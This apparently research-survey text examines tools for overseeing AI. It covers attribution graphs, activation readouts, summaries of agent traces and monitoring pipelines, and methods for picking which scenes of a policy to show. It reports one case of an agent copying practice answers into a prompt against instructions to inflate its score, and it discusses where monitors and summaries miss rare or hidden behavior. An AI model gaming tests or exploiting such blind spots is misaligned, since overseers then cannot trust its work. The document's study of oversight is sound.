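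A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks of neurons that process it. Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by swapping the neurons for sparse features trained to predict the blocks' outputs. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the blocks' outputs at that layer and every later one. A replacement with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

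Half is too low for explaining a particular output, so the researchers force an exact match for each prompt. They keep the attention patterns from the original run and add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the activity. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so it marks a part of the computation that the graph leaves unexplained. The corrected model gives exactly the original output only because it was built to, and it could still reach that output in a different way from the original model.

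The other nodes are active features, the prompt's tokens and the possible outputs. The number on each arrow is a fixed weight multiplied by the strength of the feature or token the arrow comes from. A feature's input is the sum of the numbers on its incoming arrows.

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features compute the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9, while others estimate the sum's rough size, and the two paths combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92. The model answered 91, so the two-path account is broadly right but wrong about this detail.

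Two scores measure how much of a graph is explained rather than left to error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. For one example prompt, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because some influence is lost to error nodes at each step of a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from explained sources, 64% of the influence can be traced back through two steps and 41% through four.

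Features that span several layers make paths shorter, which improves the score and makes the graph easier to read. In one comparison, they reduced the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But they can also hide real steps. On a prompt about capital cities, a graph made with single-layer features showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly strengthening each other. The graph made with multi-layer features didn't show this interaction, though it may well occur in the model.

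### Pruning the graph and grouping its nodes

An unpruned graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. The pruning program calculates how much each node influences the output along all paths, direct and indirect, and removes the least influential ones. Completeness then counts the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, stronger pruning gave these results:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
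|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to completeness, or about 0.4 of a percentage point per node. Going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04 of a percentage point per node. If a node takes 20 seconds to read, the default graph of 55 nodes takes 18 minutes and the largest, with 236, takes 79. The default seems reasonable for a general look, though it leaves three-tenths of the weighted input missing or unexplained. These figures are for a single prompt, but in general Ameisen and colleagues could cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of completeness.

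Even the pruned graphs are hard to read because many features are near-duplicates. Twelve prompts that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to output "during" had no "say 'during'" feature in common, and features became more specialized as the dictionary grew. The researchers therefore merge related features by hand into supernodes. In a graph for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merge them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym.

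This merging depends on the question, as HELM's choice of facts does. The same three features might need separate boxes if the overseer asked about something other than an acronym. Labels also lose information. A supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, and an overseer who reads only the label wouldn't expect "synergy" to affect the supernode.

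Ameisen and colleagues scored the fidelity of the full and pruned graphs, but not of the final diagrams, which are the version most people would read. When drawing the diagrams, they deliberately omitted necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a math problem.

The researchers tested some of the diagrams' claims by changing features in the original model. The influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. The tests of supernodes were lenient, because the researchers mostly checked the direction of an effect and usually picked the layer where the intervention worked best.

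These graphs can't answer some questions, however many nodes an overseer keeps. For a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features that follow the token "B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on which tokens the model attended to, and the method takes attention as given. When the model refused a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its origin.

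The graphs also omit inactive features, though "why not?" questions are often about them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when it recognizes a name. To explain why it made up an answer, an analyst needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but tens of millions of other features were off too. Ameisen and colleagues narrow the search by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin and looking at features active in either. An analyst could use an overseer's foil in the same way, to choose which inactive features to add to the graph.

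### Automatic grouping

Grouping by hand is slow, and in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could replace it. Several have appeared since. *ADAG* (2026) groups features that have similar causes and similar effects across a set of prompts. It scores each pair by the harmonic mean of the two similarities and counts negative values as zero. Two features whose causes have a similarity of 0.9 and whose effects have a similarity of −0.5 therefore score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.2. This avoids grouping a feature that promotes an answer with one that suppresses it.

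*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) merges features with the same role and name into groups, then tests the groups by intervention. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the test suppresses the features grouped under one place and amplifies those grouped under another. Because even an arbitrary set of influential features could change the answer, a control changes equally influential features without regard to the groups. This is a better test than judging whether a group looks sensible.

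In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), the language model GPT-5 mini groups the 50 most influential features first, adds the rest in batches, and then revises the groups. Group names must be in everyday language and under five words long. The model leaves features ungrouped if they are only weakly related to the prompt or output, which makes the graph cleaner. This rule is risky for oversight. If a coding agent fixing a date format had an active feature for evading a test, that feature might look unrelated to the prompt and be left ungrouped. An overseer using such a graph should read the ungrouped features too, starting with the most influential.

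### Reading activity out in words

Other methods skip the graph and describe the activity in words. An early technique, the logit lens, turns the activity at a given point into a single token. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activity, so the overseer can set the level of detail through her question. She could ask what the agent is working on and then whether it has noticed a password. The paper focuses mainly on explaining a model with another of the same type. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shares one explainer across several different language models, with a small adapter for each, and performs about as well as strong methods in which models explain themselves.

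Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, come with a measure of fidelity. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how one copy of a model writes a text about the activity and another tries to rebuild the activity from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by the share of variance explained, as for sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the texts readable and informative for three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, but the texts also made false claims about what the model had read, and further training didn't make these less frequent. False claims can persist because the reward depends on the rebuilt activity, not on whether each sentence is true. A false detail doesn't lower the reward if the second copy has learned to ignore it, and may even raise it if the pair has come to use the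 detail as a code.

An overseer can check claims about the input against the agent's trace, but the trace can't confirm the claims she most needs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading activity can beat reading the transcript only where the activity contains something that the transcript lacks. There is evidence that this happens, since activation oracles have recovered secrets that researchers trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations. The paper also describes explanations that drew on the explainer's own processing instead of the monitored model's. If a readout indicates that a coding agent has recognized a test, the overseer still needs to confirm it by intervention, as she would with a probe.

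## Summaries and detail in the records of language-model agents

Most people who delegate work to an agent will never look inside its network. They usually get a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning text, actions and observations, often with a summary on top. A trace is already in words and covers one finished run, so it should be easier to describe at several levels of detail than a whole policy. But it can be very long. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, measured 3,973 traces of agents fixing software bugs and found an average of 35,664 lines, which would take almost ten hours to read at one second a line.

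### Five levels of one run

In a study of the browser-using agent Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had people ask how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and planned four visits. An overseer could read the record of such a run at five levels:

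| Level | Content for the aquarium question |
|---|---|
| Raw steps | Every click, page, screenshot and piece of reasoning text |
| Groups of steps | "Looked up the daily ticket prices" |
| Decisions | Assumed the family lives outside Washington State; estimated a youth price it couldn't find |
| Requirements | Two adults, both children, four visits, each marked as met or not |
| Outcome | The saving in dollars |

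The groups are an ordinary abstraction in which each step belongs to one group, so opening a group shows exactly which steps it merged. The evidence for decisions and requirements can be spread across many steps. Checking "four visits", for example, may take one line of arithmetic and a web page from twenty steps earlier. A decision may not appear as a step at all. The aquarium's website offers resident prices only to visitors who tick a box, so the agent made its assumption about where the family lives by leaving the box unticked. An overseer could read every step and not notice that assumption. To move between these levels, she needs a person or program to have linked each decision and requirement to its evidence.

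Programs can already do the simpler grouping. Graphectory Viewer sorts a coding agent's commands into phases, such as finding the bug, patching it and validating the patch. The phase depends on context, so a test counts as looking for the bug if it runs before an edit and as validation if it runs after. Repeated commands share a node, which makes loops visible. The average graph has about 35 nodes, and merging repeats shrinks the graphs by only about 15%. Most of the reduction comes from hiding each step's text behind a clickable node, so the graph is more like a table of contents than a summary.

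Five people used the graph to find traces with certain features and got 21 of 25 answers right, compared with 2 of 25 using a command-line viewer. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because everyone used the graph after the viewer and one task favored the graph. That task was to find a thought longer than 700 characters, and the size of each arrowhead in the graph shows the length of a thought. None of the tasks involved judging whether an agent had done its work correctly.

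### Summaries of many runs

Some problems don't show up in any single record. A user who asks an agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Anthropic faced this problem after October 2024, when it released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's two-stage monitoring method.

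First, a language model compresses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit into the model's input at once, so the model then summarizes them together in a report, usually covering all those from one user. The report breaks down the types of use, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a harm category, which determines whether a person reviews the case.

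A reviewer starts with the report. If she agrees that the behavior it describes looks suspicious, she reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model that wrote the report also chose the citations and could have picked the few interactions that fit its conclusion.

The method flagged things that its instructions didn't mention, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor faults.

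Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage reports harder to grade because they contain broader inferences. They call the reports highly reliable in practice but give no comparable figure. The review procedure would also tend to make the reports look better than they are. Reviewers open the original interactions only when a report looks suspicious, so they can catch a false alarm but would miss a harmless-looking report that had left something out.

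### How an error passes upward

The second stage has no access to the original interactions, so it uses any false statement in a first-stage summary as evidence and can't recover anything the summary omits.

How much inaccurate summaries matter depends on what the overseer is looking for. Suppose a report covers 200 interactions and 4% of the first-stage summaries are inaccurate. About eight of the report's summaries will then be faulty, and the chance that none are is about 1 in 3,500. These errors hardly matter if the overseer is looking for a click farm, because if 150 of the 200 interactions are fake clicks, the pattern will still be clear despite eight bad summaries.

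A user who makes one dangerous purchase among 199 ordinary requests is a different case, because only one first-stage summary can reveal the purchase. If 2% of summaries omit something important, the first stage will miss about one such purchase in fifty. This estimate assumes that the purchase is as easy to summarize as anything else, which is optimistic if the user has disguised it. Even if the first summary includes the purchase, the second-stage summary may leave it out because it is only one item in 200. Summaries of summaries therefore tend to omit rare behavior, as do state maps built from averages.

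The same problem arises with long documents. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) warn that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify a language model's fabrications. They propose using the source during merging, either by replacing the intermediate summaries with relevant passages from the original, using those passages as evidence to correct the summaries, or tying the summaries to the source with citations. With the Llama 3.1 models, these methods consistently beat plain merging on legal and narrative texts. Anthropic's citations serve a similar purpose, but a person does the checking, and only for some reports.

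An error can also start in the log that a summary is based on. One Magentic-UI user added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the user believed it, but the browser showed only two. A summary based on this log would have repeated the error, and a checklist based on it would have marked the order as complete. An overseer who doubted the summary and went down one level to the log would have found the same error there. She would have had to check the browser, because the log was only the agent's own description of what it had done.

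### The Magentic-UI studies

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used an unmodified version of Magentic-UI, which showed a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. They gave it three tasks at once. Among runs that did not hit technical errors or run out of time, the person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated the youth price. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

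The participants found the record long and repetitive. Many focused on the final result, and some opened the details only if something in the output looked wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but an estimated ticket price looks the same as a real one, so they had no reason to open the details.

The second study tested three kinds of shorter description of finished runs. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A cited text explained the answer and linked phrases to screenshots. The third, which the researchers call a specification, was a checklist of requirements followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. The full record was available beside each one. Each participant judged three runs per design, two with wrong outputs and one with a right output. Participants could also answer that there wasn't enough information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.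 The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Design | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

The ranking is suggestive at best. Each design differs from the next in the ranking by only three judgments on the incorrect outputs, and each was tested on different tasks, so the errors in the flowchart's tasks may have been harder to catch. People also spent a third longer with the checklist.

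Their explanations are more informative than the scores. Six of the twelve justified accepting a wrong output by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A description of the process makes this mistake easy, since an agent that visits the right website and compares the right prices can still misread one of them. The checklist had the opposite weakness, in that some people found it hard to connect with what the agent had done. They opened the full record eight times while using the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text.

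On average, people ranked the checklist first of the four displays for overall preference and the full record last. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would support checking, the full record came first.

The third study combined the two favorites by adding the requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links. Each requirement was marked as met, contradicted or unknown. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four runs with this display and four with one close to the original. Half the outputs in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per run.

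| Measure | Original display | Linked overview | Effect size, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The intervals are very wide. For accuracy, the interval runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the gain in speed could also be zero. The interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero, and it is based on 22 judgments from at most twelve people.

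Each display received 48 judgments, so the rise from 73% to 77% amounts to only two more correct judgments, 37 instead of 35. The published averages imply that the linked overview didn't help people catch more errors overall, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either display. The gain came from the right outputs, of which people rejected two with the original display and none with the linked overview.

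The overview may also have made people worse at knowing when to doubt themselves. With the original display, their average confidence was 3.6 when they accepted a wrong output and 5.0 when they accepted a right one, so an overseer could have used her own unease to decide what to check again. With the overview, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7, so her unease would not have helped her decide.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks on the checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green check mark, which made the error look more trustworthy than it had in the trace. A program that wrote the annotations would add its own mistakes, but it might catch some of the agent's if it compared each requirement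 with the web page instead of with the agent's account of the page.

An overview may still be useful despite these results. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. People who return to a dozen finished runs at the end of a day won't redo each task. Both displays also let people move between summaries and steps, so the study compared two ways of moving between levels and had no group that saw only one level.

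### Reported understanding and measured accuracy

Participants in the third study felt surer but did not catch more errors, so studies that only ask people how well they understood should be read with caution. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for research agents that work unattended for an hour or more. The display has three linked levels: the research goal, the agent's decisions, and the papers, hypotheses, experiments and other material it produced. A tree shows which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, along with its recorded reasons. Zooming out merges neighboring ruled-out directions into one tile, and zooming in separates them.

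Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics of their own, one in Atlas and one in a chat window with a document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items. The chat log contained the same account of abandoned directions, so the two versions differed mostly in layout. Atlas raised the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions from 3.8 to 6.0 and lowered the median workload from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Eight participants used the abandoned directions as a list of things they might try next, which is hard to do with a chat log.

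Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether the participants were right about what the agent had done, and they say their results don't establish better verification. The best evidence for better verification comes from a week in which six of the participants used Atlas for their own work. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. A lower level is meant to reveal such errors, but this is a single case. Most of the six stayed in the chat window and didn't discover the alternative views of the agent's output on their own.

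A tree of decisions can also be too coarse. In interviews before the study, one researcher said they had discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another had confirmed that the agent followed its plan and only later found an error in the implementation. Such details would appear in the tree only if the program that draws it classified them as decisions.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, measured how accurately people answered questions about an agent's run. Their interface offers four views of a run: a feed of reasoning and tool calls, a timeline of how long each activity took, a console with the commands, and a technical log. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and about another in a standard viewer with the same kinds of information.

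| Result | Standard viewer | AgentGUI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 s | 90 s | 0.023 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% | 0.031 |

One participant scored only 50% with the standard viewer. Without that score, the viewer's average would have been about 84%, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI, which agrees with the measurements.

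They agree about looking things up, however. The quiz told people what to find and gave guidance on where to find it. In one of the four runs, the agent was supposed to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. Against its instructions, it wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, and scored 100% on the practice set and 42% on the test. An overseer who wanted to know whether the agent had copied answers into the prompt would probably find out sooner in AgentGUI, but the study doesn't show whether she would think to ask. Together with the Magentic-UI results, it suggests that linked levels save time for people who already know what they are looking for. There is little evidence yet that they help anyone else.

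### What the full record leaves out

Even the longest trace contains only what the agent wrote, did and received. It doesn't include the sources the agent never opened, and a participant in the last Magentic-UI study complained that he could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. It also leaves out the computation inside the network, such as the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

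A model that can't finish a long calculation internally has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so overseers have been able to see some of its work on hard problems in the trace. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, the institute gave models mathematics problems and allowed them no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most.

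These figures are estimates of difficulty in mathematics. They show how much a model can do without writing, not how much it leaves unwritten when it is free to write. Even so, an overseer can no longer assume that a short trace means a simple decision. Jyu and colleagues noticed something similar in their traces of older coding agents, which sometimes ran complicated commands after very little reasoning text and sometimes reasoned at length before doing something trivial.

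This limits what an overseer can learn by zooming in. Suppose an agent ruled out a line of research and recorded that the question was too vague. She will find the same reason in the summary, the tree of decisions and the raw step. If something else determined the choice, she won't find it at any level of the record. She could check the record of the pizza order against the cart, but she has no similar check here.

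She can still test the reason by experiment. If she makes the question precise, reruns the agent several times and finds that it rules out the same line of research just as often, then vagueness probably didn't cause the decision.

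## Selecting which parts to show in detail

Rerunning an agent to test one of its stated reasons takes time, so an overseer can do it for only a few of the decisions in a long record. Similarly, if she opened every node in a state map or attribution graph, she would have as much to read as she would without the coarse version. The overseer can choose which parts to see in detail herself, the designer can set a fixed order, or a program can select parts by calculating a score for each one.

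### The overseer, a fixed order or a score

An overseer who chooses the parts herself can go by what worries her, which is information no program has. The coding-agent users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) used the trace to look up particular steps rather than following all of it, and some cared mainly about the final outcome. This works well for an overseer with a suspicion but, like foil-driven refinement, does little for one without. *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* compared a continuous text with answers on demand. People who asked questions made more precise criticisms, but they investigated only what they already suspected. An overseer may also stop too early, because people tend to believe they understand a system in more detail than they do, a bias that *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) calls the illusion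 of explanatory depth.

A fixed order gives every overseer the same information in the same sequence. A display for the parcel robot could always show the outcome first, then the route, then the battery, so no overseer would overlook the battery because she hadn't thought of it. But the designer sets the order before the run, so she can't adapt it to what happens. As in the weighted-loss example, extra detail helps little if the designer adds it in the wrong place.

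A score can adapt to each policy and run without effort from the overseer, but it can only detect what its formula measures, and the common formulas measure quite different things.

### Four scores

The best-known score is the gap between the best and worst action values, which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use to pick scenes from an agent's behavior:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

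A large gap means that a wrong action in that state would be costly.

Action entropy, which CAPS uses to score groups of states, also works for a single state if the policy chooses among actions with set probabilities p(a):

H(s) = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

Low entropy marks states where the policy has a firm preference. An overseer looking for hesitation would sort the states the other way.

Estimated failure probability is the chance that a run from state s ends in failure. CAPS prints a similar figure on each node. Someone has to define failure and collect enough examples of it. The score also ranks a state where failure is unavoidable above one where the right action could still prevent it.

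Finally, a program can measure disagreement, the share of visits to a region on which the coarse description predicts the wrong action. This requires only the policy's actions, and it shows the overseer where the description is misleading.

The first two scores can rank the same states in opposite orders. Suppose a delivery robot has three actions in each of two states and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's value.

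| | Landing by a staircase | Corridor junction |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | left 10, right 10, straight on −20 | left 10, right 5, wait 5 |
| Action probabilities | 50%, 50%, almost 0% | 98.7%, 0.7%, 0.7% |
| Best value minus worst | 30 | 5 |
| Action entropy | 1.00 bit | 0.12 bits |
| Best value minus second-best | 0 | 5 |

The gap ranks the landing first because going straight would send the robot down the stairs, but low entropy ranks the junction first because at the landing the robot is about equally likely to take either of two safe ways around. Someone deciding whether to allow the robot near stairs should see the landing, while someone who wants to know its usual route will learn more from the junction.

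### Highlights compared with random clips

To make a summary, HIGHLIGHTS runs 50 simulated games and keeps the five states with the largest gaps, skipping any that come too soon after another. It shows each one in a clip of 40 states, so the viewer can see what led up to the decision and what came next.

Amir and Amir tested these clips on a version of Pac-Man. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for choosing the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice with HIGHLIGHTS were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips.

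The poor result for opening clips suggests that overseers can be misled if they watch an agent from the beginning until they run out of time, as busy overseers may well do. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, which made it look worse than the weakest one.

The five most important states can also all show nearly the same scene. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the variant as with the original.

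People weren't reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In one comparison, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

### Scores that share the policy's mistakes

HIGHLIGHTS takes its values from the agent it summarizes. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may therefore fail to recognize states that a person would consider important. For example, suppose that, because low batteries were rare in training, the parcel robot's value function values taking the ramp from the store room at 7 points at either battery level. The true value with a low battery is 1.4.

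| Door, battery | Gap, policy's own values | Gap, accurate values | Chance of a stall | Disagreement with the two-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open, full | 2 | 2 | 0% | none |
| open, low | 2 | 6.6 | 0% | none |
| locked, full | 2 | 2 | 0% | none |
| locked, low | 2 | 5.6 | 20% | none |

The dangerous state is exactly as important as the other three when importance is computed from the policy's own values. Measuring the gap in value between the best action and the chosen one wouldn't help, because a policy that always takes the action it values most has a gap of zero in every state under its own values. Under accurate values, the gap is 3.6 points in the last row and zero in the others. An overseer can therefore use a policy's own values to find states where a mistake would be serious according to those values, but can't use them to find states where the policy gives the highest value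 to the wrong action.

Disagreement also misses the problem, since the two-line rule predicts every action correctly.

One remedy is to estimate the values independently. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents, which should help if the agents learned from different experience. If low batteries were rare for all of them, they may all be wrong in the same way. A simulator is more reliable where one exists. Ten simulated ramp trips with a low battery would have an 89% chance of including at least one stall, but somebody has to start the simulator with the battery low.

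Random sampling requires no values and shows the overseer ordinary behavior, but it can take many runs to find a rare state. If the robot starts with a locked door and a low battery on one run in 200, five random runs have a 2.5% chance of including one such run, and it takes 460 runs to reach 90%. Drawing one run for each combination of sensor readings would solve this problem for the robot, which has only four combinations in the store room, but not for a system with thousands.

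Besides comparing actions, a program can compare the coarse description's forecasts with what happened and flag the ones that were wrong. For example, "delivers over the ramp" is wrong on every run that stalls, whatever outcome the policy predicted. The program can flag this only after a stall has been recorded, which is too late to prevent the first accident. An overseer with time for ten scenes could reasonably divide them among scenes with high independent scores, flagged failures and random draws, because each method can miss problems that the others catch.

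Language-model agents usually have no table of action values to rank, but a second model, the monitor, can read the agent's record and pick out decisions for the user to verify. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models as monitors. In one task, the researchers changed five behaviors of a working program in ways its existing tests didn't catch, and the monitor had to find the changes. Another task used 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. The best monitor scored about 0.52 out of 1 for identifying that decision. Organizing the evidence into a graph of linked behaviors beforehand improved the score for seven of the eight models, by 0.01 to 0.10.

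These monitors would be useful as an additional check, but an overseer who read only what they selected would miss a lot. The true miss rate may be higher than the score indicates, because the correct answers in the real sessions come from users' objections, so the test contains no decisions that users failed to notice.

### Adding explanations to the selected scenes

A clip shows what a policy did in an important state but not why. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding saliency maps, which highlight parts of the image, would help explain why. They trained three neural networks to play Pac-Man with different rewards. One got the normal rewards, one got points only for the power pills that make ghosts edible, and one lost extra points whenever a ghost ate it.

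Researchers divided 133 people into four groups. Each group saw five scenes per agent, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps. Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining or losing points for their selections. They then chose the better player from each pair of agents.

| Scenes | Saliency maps | Average score for picking objects | Better player chosen |
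|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | no | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing the scenes well mattered more than adding saliency maps to them. It significantly improved the object scores with or without maps, and improved the choice of player without maps (p = 0.014). Adding maps made no significant difference to either measure. People who had both the selected scenes and the maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better than people who had only the selected scenes, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

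Many participants seem to have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of their justifications in the first task mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it hadn't yet learned what to attend to. In a shorter version of the paper, Huber and colleagues add that researchers studying explanations for single decisions always have to choose which decisions to explain, and that this choice may affect the results.

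For these agents, Huber and colleagues replaced the gap between the best and worst action values with the gap between the best and second-best. The game has nine joystick actions, several of which do the same thing, and two of the agents clearly neglected some of them. The values of neglected actions can be arbitrarily low, which makes the worst value meaningless. However, the new score can also miss important states, such as the landing by the staircase, which would score zero because the robot has two equally good ways to avoid falling.

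Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with bars that divide an action's value by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

In a driving game, for example, one bar shows the points the agent predicts it will get from speeding up, and another shows the points it predicts from changing lanes. The network learns each part separately, so the bars show the numbers it uses to choose an action.

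The researchers analyzed answers from 127 people for the driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants were asked which of two rewards an agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent. The bars significantly improved their answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS scenes led to better answers than random scenes only in Pac-Man, and only without the bars. Using the bars with HIGHLIGHTS scenes was no better overall than using them with random scenes.

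The combination looked better when an agent's preferences were close. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of people who saw both bars and HIGHLIGHTS clips got the order right, compared with 44% with bars and random clips, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18% with random clips alone. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap. In the similar Pac-Man case, only 31% of people who saw the combination got the order right, no better than guessing among three answers.

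This task also suited the bars unusually well, because people could read the answer almost directly from them. The bars would probably have been less useful to someone who wanted to know when the car might crash. They also reproduce the policy's mistakes. With accurate values, the parcel robot's low-battery ramp trip would have a bar of −4 points for stalling, but that bar would be missing if the robot had never learned about the risk.

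### Scenes for a person who can take over

Both studies asked people to judge agents, whereas many overseers have to decide when to step in. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, consider a person who can take over from a driving policy for a set number of steps, at a cost each time. Before the drive, she watches a summary of five recorded episodes. A program picks them by training a simple model on the candidate episodes alone and testing how well it predicts the policy elsewhere:

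score = the average of log P(a | s) over states outside the summary

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the simple model gives to the policy's actual action. A summary is therefore good if a learner could work out the rest of the policy's behavior from it. Trying every set of five episodes would take too long, so the program repeatedly recombines the best sets found so far.

The researchers built a policy with a known flaw. It drove well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or, in another version, only slowed down. They showed each of 160 people a summary with either a high or a low score, followed by ten pairs of paused driving scenes. For each pair, participants chose the scene in which they would take over. Five pairs had a correct answer, and participants who saw high-scoring summaries did better on those pairs (p = 0.02).

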